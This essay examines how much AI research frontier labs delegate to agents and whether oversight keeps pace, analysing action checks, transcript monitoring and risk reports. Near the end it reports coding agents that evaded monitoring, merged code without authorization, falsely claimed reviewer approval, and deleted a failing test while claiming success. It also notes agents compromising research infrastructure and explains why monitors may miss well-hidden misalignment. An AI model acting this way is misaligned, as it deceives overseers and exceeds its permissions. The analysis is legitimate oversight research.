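Suppose an uncaught failure costs the lab $200 and costs other people $5,000, perhaps because the agent damages another company's systems. The task then costs the lab $138 if it uses the agent without checks, about $247 with checks and $300 if it does the work by hand, so it skips the checks. If the lab counted everyone's losses, the costs would be $2,838 without checks, about $517 with checks and $300 by hand, and it would do the task by hand. The lab correctly chooses the cheapest option for itself, but that option has the highest total cost.

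Legal liability can narrow this gap by making a company pay for the harm it causes others, but no court can collect more than the company has. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a careless company might be so large and powerful that its eventual failure would be little consolation, because it might bring down civilization with it. They propose preventing such a concentration of power, which is a job for public policy and not something a lab would do out of self-interest.

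The lab might do nothing to prevent hidden misalignment even if it bore the whole cost. In the example, a check catches nine failures in ten, which might be realistic for broken code. But an agent that pursued its own aims and tried to hide it would make its work look right to the person checking. If checks almost never caught such failures, the lab would spend $60 on each check and prevent almost nothing. It would also have no past losses from which to estimate *L*, so its experience could lead it to check for bugs but not for sabotage.

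Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a company will not trust a system with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. For example, a company would not give more responsibility to a robot that stole paper clips because it had been told to fetch them as quickly as possible. They also think that agents trained to pursue a single goal over a long period will usually be useless before they are dangerous, like the game-playing agent that circled the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. They regard a system that only pretends to be aligned as an engineering problem, and think developers have the advantage because they can inspect the system's internal workings and use other AI to help detect deception.

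Gradual promotion should filter out systems that are incompetent or take instructions too literally. It is much less reliable against a system that behaves well because it expects people to check, since such a system would pass every early test. Developers may learn to detect this, but Narayanan and Kapoor later agreed with the *AI 2027* group that evaluations often fail to reveal misalignment. Until evaluations improve, a lab's self-interest offers little protection against such systems.

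### Misjudging what agents are worth

A lab can also delegate too much because it overestimates how much its agents help. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found this kind of overestimate among software developers in the first half of 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on large software projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took them about two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. On those tasks, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

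Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts also expected savings, with economists predicting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%. The developers had a fairly good idea of which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

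Unreliable output seems to have been part of the reason. The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced, most reported making major changes to its code, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left the AI less room to help. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better AI could soon speed up even these developers.

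AI tools probably no longer slow developers down, as early-2025 tools did in the original trial. A follow-up by METR (2026), which began in August 2025, included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no speedup. But METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. The original slowdown is therefore weak evidence about the agents that labs use today.

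Technical workers may still have been overestimating AI's benefits in 2026. Between February and April of that year, METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them, including software engineers, researchers and founders. At the median, respondents said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. AI can help someone build a dashboard quickly, for example, even if the dashboard matters little to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed especially large gains. It found public work by only two of them and was confident that both had overstated the benefit.

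A lab that judged its speedup by how fast its staff felt they were working would make similar mistakes, and its managers might remove checks to protect a speedup that was partly imaginary. Underestimating the loss from a failure could be worse. If the lab in the example thinks *L* is $300 when it is $3,000, it skips the check and expects to pay $192. Its true average cost is $1,650, more than five times the cost of doing the task by hand. This would be over-delegation even if the lab had no competitors, though in a race it might have less time to discover the mistake.

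Narayanan described a deeper version of the same problem in a note about figures that Anthropic published on its use of agents. People can see at once when individual researchers become more productive, Narayanan wrote, but can judge real scientific progress only in retrospect, so they may aim for the wrong thing. Narayanan also suspects that researchers who all use similar AI models will gradually have more similar ideas, and that it is too early to know whether this will hurt companies that rely heavily on AI for research.

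### How defenders of the argument can reply

Defenders can answer that labs have good reasons to notice and correct these errors. Anthropic pointed out that the conditions that slowed METR's developers, such as large codebases they already knew well, closely matched the work its own staff chose not to delegate. It also cited METR's trial as a reason to treat its own staff's estimates with caution. Labs sometimes pull back after failures, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. But each of these corrections began after somebody had noticed a problem.

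Checking may also become cheaper. Suppose the lab in the example gets an automated reviewer that costs $2 per task and catches a third of failures. Using it is better than skipping checks when *L* is above about $311, whereas a human check was worth paying for only above $423. The lab would therefore check more of its work, purely to save money. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewer catches the failures that matter most.

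*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they would previously have improved in two, and that AI assistance was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. METR described the estimate as very uncertain. Anthropic commissioned the work and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. Even so, the estimate is evidence against the idea that agents are a net burden to a frontier lab.

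Anthropic's experience does much less to weaken the narrower claim that agents are a burden when nobody checks them, because its staff were still reviewing code and choosing research directions. People also stayed involved at OpenAI. In the six months before its September 2026 report, they intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Neither company's figures show whether removing human checks would speed up research or slow it down.

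Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if agents take over every task that someone can clearly specify, because essential work that is hard to define will remain between those tasks. The precedent is software companies, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Narayanan thinks this bottleneck is good for safety, provided people have enough opportunities to oversee the process and companies invest enough in understanding and controlling their AI.

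Those conditions might not hold in a lab that let AI systems build their successors without human involvement. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) again named recursive self-improvement as a possible exception to the view of AI as a normal technology. The note on Anthropic's figures describes full recursive self-improvement as the point where people could lose control of AI, and proposes regulating that closed loop directly instead of relying on limits on computing power.

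## How much research the labs have handed over so far

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how much of their research AI agents carry out, and in November METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic. Until then, people outside the labs relied mostly on anecdotes, staff surveys and public benchmarks. Benchmarks are a weak guide to delegation because a model can pass one without anyone trusting it with real work. For example, AI systems' scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper by rerunning its code, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, but this doesn't show how much work the labs delegated. Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

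### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index applies Epoch AI's automation levels to a list of Anthropic's own tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model development tasks from them. It sorted these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

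By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" corresponds to AL4 on Epoch AI's scale. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so around two thirds must have been at AL3, where an agent does large chunks of a task under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, put the company's verb in quotation marks, which seems wise because at AL4 a person still makes the request and supervises the result. The 26% is therefore not the share of work done without supervision. It is also not directly comparable with the answers about full delegation in Anthropic's 2025 survey, because some staff may have taken "full delegation" to mean no checking at all.

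Even so, going from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is fast. Part of the jump may come from where the boundary between AL3 and AL4 is set. An engineer who used to choose between an agent's explanations of a fault, and now only approves its repair, has moved that task from AL3 to AL4. If a lot of work was just short of AL4 in February, a moderate improvement in the models could have moved much of it to AL4 at once. The change in how people work would still be real, but the steep rise would exaggerate how suddenly the agents improved.

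This makes it risky to project the trend forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Such projections depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 90% around December 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points gets there in early 2027. Either way, the 90% would be work at AL4, and a lab could reach it with a person still approving every result.

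Another problem with the index is that Claude both researched and rated each task, and two models from the same family are likely to share blind spots. If one accepts a confident summary in a work log as proof that an agent did most of a job, the other may too. Agreement between Claude's ratings and those of the staff who do the work would be only partly reassuring, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

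The source material may also inflate the figure. Agents log everything they do in detail, but two researchers who decide over lunch to drop a line of work may leave no record, so an index built from documents will probably miss some of the work people still do themselves. The task list also dates from July, when staff were already working with agents, so it may contain many small jobs that nobody would have done without them.

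None of these problems seems large enough to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way. They give more reason to doubt the exact figures than the increase itself. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organizations, give them access comparable to its own risk staff's, and have them monitor metrics like this one.

### The share of code that Claude writes

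A simpler measure is the share of code that AI writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Anthropic's figure in its headline and reports that Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. AI's total share on GitHub must be higher, because Claude Code is only one of several coding agents. But the gap between 4.5% and 80% is large enough to suggest that Anthropic relies on its own agent far more than other software developers do.

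Anthropic's typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, people wrote the other 20%, or 1.6 times the total an engineer merged in 2024. It is hard to believe that they wrote this much while also directing agents and reviewing their output. The 80% may be a rounded minimum, since at 87.5% the human part would equal the 2024 total, or the two figures may be based on different ways of counting code.

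The share of code Claude writes doesn't measure how many of the decisions it makes. An engineer who specifies every function and has Claude write it would score the same as one who asks for a finished program and never reads it. The 80% figure is good evidence that Anthropic has delegated most of its code-writing, which could be any level from AL2 upward on Epoch AI's scale.

### OpenAI's figures

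In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays of running time for every workday of human labor, according to the company's September report. Before June, agents' total running time had been lower than people's working time.

An agent-workday is eight hours, so 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 agent-hours for each person's working day, as eWeek calculates. One agent running day and night would produce about that total, but a researcher could also reach it by running twelve agents for two hours each. The total includes subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task. Six hours spent on a dead end count as much as six hours spent solving the problem, so 3.1 agent-workdays are not equivalent to 3.1 days of a researcher's work.

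The average also hides large differences between people. The median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, but a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Out of every hundred researchers, the ten heaviest users therefore accounted for at least $70,000 a day, and the fifty lightest for about $30,000 at most. A small group seems to have reorganized its work around agents much more thoroughly than the rest. (OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.)

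OpenAI also sorted agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of tasks. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share. However, OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, and planning takes few of them. One paragraph on which experiment to run next could matter more than fifty pages of code for an experiment.

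Some of the most convincing evidence is that researchers at OpenAI asked their colleagues for help less often. Posts fell in one of the company's main internal channels for technical questions, and as far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Attendance also fell at the office hours several teams held to help with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence does not depend on researchers' estimates of their own productivity, and they would probably have gone back to their colleagues if the agents' answers had kept failing.

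In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. This is harder to interpret, because OpenAI's computing power grew a lot over the same period, and researchers with more chips would have run more experiments even without agents.

### How often the agents succeed

Success rates are more useful to a lab deciding what to delegate. In November, OpenAI estimated that agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The gain looks larger for longer projects. If a project needs three such tasks in a row and the outcomes are independent, an agent would complete all three about 1% of the time at the March rate and about 10% at the November rate. That is still far too low for a lab to let an agent run such a project unsupervised.

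The average covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Both are engineering tasks, which complicates the idea that engineering is easy to automate and ideas are hard. Agents may do better at checking training runs because they can compare a few readings with their expected values, whereas inference code has to be fast and correct and fit into a large existing system.

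These rates depend on another AI judge. In its September report, OpenAI said that an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. That is reasonable for measuring clear successes and failures, but research produces many results that nobody can judge at the time, such as an inconclusive experiment or a promising but untested idea. If the November estimates exclude these too, the 46% applies mainly to work that is relatively easy to check.

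Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. As they learn what agents are good at, they may hand over more suitable tasks, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same, or they may hand over harder ones, which lowers it. Sorting tasks by the time a person would need removes only part of this effect, because two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ enormously in difficulty.

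People stepped in during more than half of even the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI says its new research intern can carry out tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true, since an intern can finish a long job with help. But the "intern" label describes how much work an agent can take on under direction, and readers could easily mistake it for a measure of research autonomy.

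People at OpenAI still choose what to study and which findings deserve more work, and they make the final decisions about scaling up, pausing or deploying a system. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as the figures for code and experiments.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

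In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure progress directly by looking at how quickly the company's models improve. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access, including metrics on two stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and forecasts for a future model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October, and held about fifteen interviews.

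Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic brought METR in while preparing to go public and while its chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down. The company could therefore have had reasons to welcome either a high or a low estimate.

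METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| How METR compared the two periods | New rate as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
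| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment for Anthropic | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz points out that an estimate published before METR included the newest internal models was about 1.7. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when the model Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace.

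METR guesses that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI speeds it up by a factor of about 1.7. With the same AI share, that factor would be only about 1.2 if progress is 1.3 times as fast as it used to be, and about 2.1 if it is 3 times as fast. METR's evidence does not rule out any of these figures.

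The cause of the speedup is harder to establish than the speedup itself. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Globaia reports that METR ruled out the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training computing power, and that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". This matches the absence of AL5 from Anthropic's index and suggests that a lab can speed up a great deal while people still direct the work.

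Readers cannot check much of this and have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had occurred. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it. METR has criticized Anthropic's analysis more than once, which is some reason to trust it.

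### A disagreement about whether the rate has doubled

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions for reaching it. Overall capability must be improving, or Anthropic must expect it to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. AI's automation of that research must also be a plausible cause.

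In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

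METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had written in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

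The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the range of 1.3 to 3 that METR considers possible, so Anthropic could honestly have concluded either way. Still, its published wording sounded more certain than its own analysis justified, which is a reason for caution about lab figures in general.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more, as Cotra argues. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on "compute multipliers", Anthropic's name for better methods that get more out of the same chips. Let *σ* be the share of normal growth in capability that comes from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the overall rate requires methods to improve *m* times as fast, where

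(1 − *σ*) + *σm* = 2, so *m* = 1 + 1/*σ*.

If *σ* is between a half and two thirds, *m* is between 2.5 and 3, which Cotra thinks is a reasonable range. She widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's contribution to it.

Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so if computing power stays on its old path, *m* times as much progress requires *m*² times as much labor. Two to three times as much progress would therefore require 4 to 9 times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labor needed to keep up the pace rises with time. Cotra roughly guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labor by about 10, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed. Anthropic staff informally put the figure at around 12.

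This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the requirement depends heavily on how much labor matters relative to computing power. If labor matters twice as much, the exponent falls from 2 to 1.5 and the requirement from 4–9 to about 3–5. If computing power matters twice as much, the exponent rises to 3 and the requirement to 8–27. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how much informed people differ. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than it observed, or about 40 if staff were four times as productive. Redwood Research guessed about 5, and understood the AI Futures Project's model to require around 8.

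Staff reports are also unreliable. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for basing part of an earlier risk report on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. A figure of 12 from informal reports deserves at least as much doubt. The benchmark trend is better evidence of acceleration than the reported productivity gains, even though it covers only well-specified tasks.

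### Google DeepMind and the Chinese labs

Neither Google DeepMind nor the leading Chinese labs appear to have published comparable figures on agent use, success rates or automation levels. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away, but his prediction doesn't show how much research the company has already delegated. The evidence on delegation therefore comes from two American companies that chose to publish it. Other labs might be moving more slowly, or just as fast without disclosing it.

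Labs have also begun to share data on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's trend since GPT-3.5, and in December Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. These trends can help outsiders compare the pace of progress at different labs. But they leave out the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so they miss much of what makes an agent useful for research. They also don't show whether people or AI agents did the work.

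### Which position expected this

Cotra and Kokotajlo were the most accurate about speed. In *AI 2027*, AI makes the leading lab's algorithms improve 50% faster by early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. Cotra's estimate of a two- to threefold speedup for Anthropic's methods in October 2026 falls between those two figures, and Mowshowitz thinks the real speedup is several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is rough, because *AI 2027* compares progress with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compares Anthropic with its own past. It also depends on one lab's accelerating benchmark scores. Still, many forecasters seem to have underestimated the speedup. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

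The slow-adoption view fits this evidence worst, at least inside the labs. Most American firms that used AI in early 2026 used it in three or fewer business functions, while Anthropic's index rose from under 1% to 26% in the six months to August. One would expect this gap if frontier labs resemble General Electric in 1892 more than they resemble the average factory. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that the labs have mostly handed over execution, and that people still make the decisions that depend on unwritten knowledge. But they also agreed with the *AI 2027* group in Asterisk that research would speed up "not dramatically" before AI could do nearly everything. Under Anthropic's own policy, a doubling counts as dramatic, and METR's estimate is close to a doubling even though AI cannot yet do the most important work alone. If the estimate is right, both groups underestimated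 how much partial automation can speed up research.

The view that unreliable agents create more work than they save better explains which work labs have delegated than how quickly they have delegated it. As this view predicts, agents do well at checks on training runs and poorly at complex code, and people have kept the choices that take longest to prove right or wrong. Yet OpenAI's researchers greatly increased their use of agents during months when the agents, working without help, failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks. Evidently, a lab will use an unreliable agent heavily if it is cheap to run and its failures are easy to catch.

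The three views would be easier to tell apart if agents began to take over research planning. At OpenAI, planning was still a minimal part of agents' output in August, although every other kind of work had grown over the previous eight months. If planning stays minimal while agents' success at coding keeps rising, Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on unwritten knowledge will look much better justified. If planning grows as quickly as AL4 work did at Anthropic, their case for slow adoption inside a lab will be very weak.

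## Whether oversight has kept pace

By August 2026, agents led about a quarter of Anthropic's research, up from almost none earlier in the year. That share would not be excessive if the checks on their work had improved as quickly. The company published a snapshot of those checks in September 2026. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that one reason to measure them is that an agent can now pass dozens of separate tasks to subagents. Someone who approves a single request may set off a great deal of work that no person looks at.

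### From an agent's action to a human reader

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at once on a single platform at Anthropic. Before an agent can delete a folder to free space on a computing cluster, for example, an automated check examines the proposed action and allows or blocks it. The check blocked roughly one action for every 47,000 decisions it made.

If the check allows the deletion, the folder is gone, but the agent leaves a transcript of what it did. Software later scans the transcripts and flags about 100,000 a week as possible problems. People see about 50 of those, or roughly one in 2,000, and this process doesn't show them any transcripts that the software did not flag.

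Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* separates monitoring that happens after the fact from measures that can stop an agent before it does damage, such as sandboxes, reviews of proposed code changes and security around the model's weights. The distinction matters most when a mistake can't be undone. If an agent deletes a folder and a reviewer notices the next day, an engineer can probably restore it from a backup, but nobody can take back a password that an agent has posted on the internet.

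Software has to do most of this work. If each of the 30,000 agents took one action a minute, the check would make 1.8 million decisions an hour and block about 38 of them. Having a person spend one minute on each decision would require 30,000 people on duty at all times. Relying on automated checks is therefore not over-delegation in itself, but oversight then depends heavily on how many dangerous actions those checks catch.

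### Why a low block rate does not show safety

One block in 47,000 sounds reassuring, as though agents almost never try anything they shouldn't. But the rate depends on the check as well as the agents. Let *q* be the share of proposed actions that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous actions that the check blocks, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it blocks by mistake. The block rate is then

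*qc* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

Anthropic's figure comes to about 21 blocks per million decisions. Very different situations would produce the same number:

| Dangerous actions per million | Share the check blocks | Harmless actions blocked | Total blocks | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not matter | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 21 | 100% | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| 42 | 50% | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| 2,100 | 1% | 0 | 21 | 2,079 |

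A falling block rate would be just as ambiguous. Agents might be behaving better, or they might be making kinds of mistakes that the check doesn't detect. The company might also have loosened the check after staff complained about interruptions.

To tell these situations apart, a lab has to estimate *c* separately, for example by running the check on actions the lab already knows are dangerous and counting how many it blocks. Anthropic describes evaluations of its after-the-fact monitoring in an appendix to the risk report. Such tests are much more informative than a block rate, but they can include only the kinds of misbehavior that their writers have thought of.

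In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, drawn from a public dataset and the research organization Transluce's own work. Around 2% of sessions contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and around 2% contained severe cases of overstating success. Some agents merged code without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

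If each of the sessions with monitor evasion contained one dangerous action, the average session would need about 940 actions for the rate of dangerous actions to match Anthropic's block rate of one in 47,000. With 100 actions per session, dangerous actions would be about nine times as common as Anthropic's blocks. The comparison shows that a very low block rate can coexist with fairly common misbehavior. It does not show that Anthropic's check misses eight out of nine dangerous actions, because the sessions involved other users and probably other models, and a check on actions isn't designed to catch an agent that exaggerates in its final summary.

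### What 50 transcripts can establish

The 50 transcripts that reach people each week have a similar problem. They are presumably the most worrying of the 100,000 flagged transcripts rather than a random sample, which makes them useful for finding problems, if the software ranks them well, but poor for estimating how many others there are. Even if 50 transcripts were chosen at random and all were harmless, the rule of thumb that gives an upper limit of 3/*N* would still allow for serious problems in 6% of flagged transcripts, or 6,000 a week.

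Neither method covers transcripts that the software never flagged. A lab could learn about those by having people read some at random. If they read 3,000 and found nothing seriously wrong, the lab could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged transcripts had serious problems, at least for problems a reader would recognize. At 15 minutes each, that is 750 hours of reading, or a week's work for about 19 people. A company running 30,000 agents could probably do this occasionally.

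A careful human reviewer could not tell whether an agent had hidden its aims well enough to fool them. Automated reviewers have the same problem and may also share the agent's blind spots.

### How much computing power goes to safety

Anthropic also estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, while research driven by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

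Anthropic presents these numbers as a snapshot, and one week may not be typical. A single large training run could change the shares a lot. Anthropic also expects its figures to shift if labs coordinate to slow down. The 6% therefore reflects what the company chose while its rivals had not slowed down.

The 6% figure does not by itself show how much Anthropic cares about safety, because computing power is only one of the things safety work needs. Studying a suspicious transcript may take an expert a week and almost no computing, while testing a new training method can occupy thousands of chips. The same 6% is also twice as much computing if the total budget doubles. There is no generally accepted figure for how much would be enough.

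The estimate will be more useful if Anthropic repeats it, because labs have promised to move AI labor toward safety as their agents improve. If AI-driven research rose from 12% to 40% of the total while safety work stayed at 6%, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that the shift was happening. Anthropic notes that computing power is one of the easiest inputs to AI research for others to verify, so outsiders could check this promise without taking a lab's word for it.

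### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A better way to judge oversight is to have an outsider examine a company's whole argument that its agents are safe. METR has done this for several parts of Anthropic's risk reports. It has generally agreed with the company's conclusions but doubted that the reports establish them.

In the report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report to go on. METR's confidence came largely from evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". More seriously, the company had overlooked the possibility that AI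 could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, which is close to what METR thinks happened over the following months.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's security implications, describes the company as noticeably less confident in that rating because models had become too capable for its best task-based tests. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can no longer show how far its abilities extend.

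The argument in the misalignment section of the August report rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Later claims are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from milder kinds. Anthropic is much less sure about the worst case, and considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had misaligned aims in all circumstances and nobody knew.

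Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

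Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The criticisms therefore probably reflect the reviewers' real views, though examining the systems themselves might have changed those views.

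They call the risk low because the agents cannot yet do much harm. The risk therefore rises each time a lab improves its agents, unless its safeguards improve as well. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as they used to, so a low rating made for this reason does not stay accurate for long.

In November, METR published its review of the section on automated research, for which it had much better access to private data. It judged the risk to be low, but suspected that Anthropic's mid-July models had already passed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are consistent, because an early warning threshold is meant to be passed while there is still time to prepare. A lab that recognizes only months later that it has passed the threshold has less time to prepare than intended.

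Words like "low" also leave plenty of room for disagreement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether a model that does well has better aims or has only learned during training to do well on such tests. Without an agreed method, an outside evaluator who checks a lab's risk estimate is comparing the lab's informed judgment with their own.

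### Safeguards that were not running

All the calculations above assume that the safeguards are switched on. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI who helped develop the idea of the oversight gap, told reporters in late September that safeguards inside the labs often are not. He described models that "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and said that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents in which agents broke into other companies' systems, but did not link it to a specific one.

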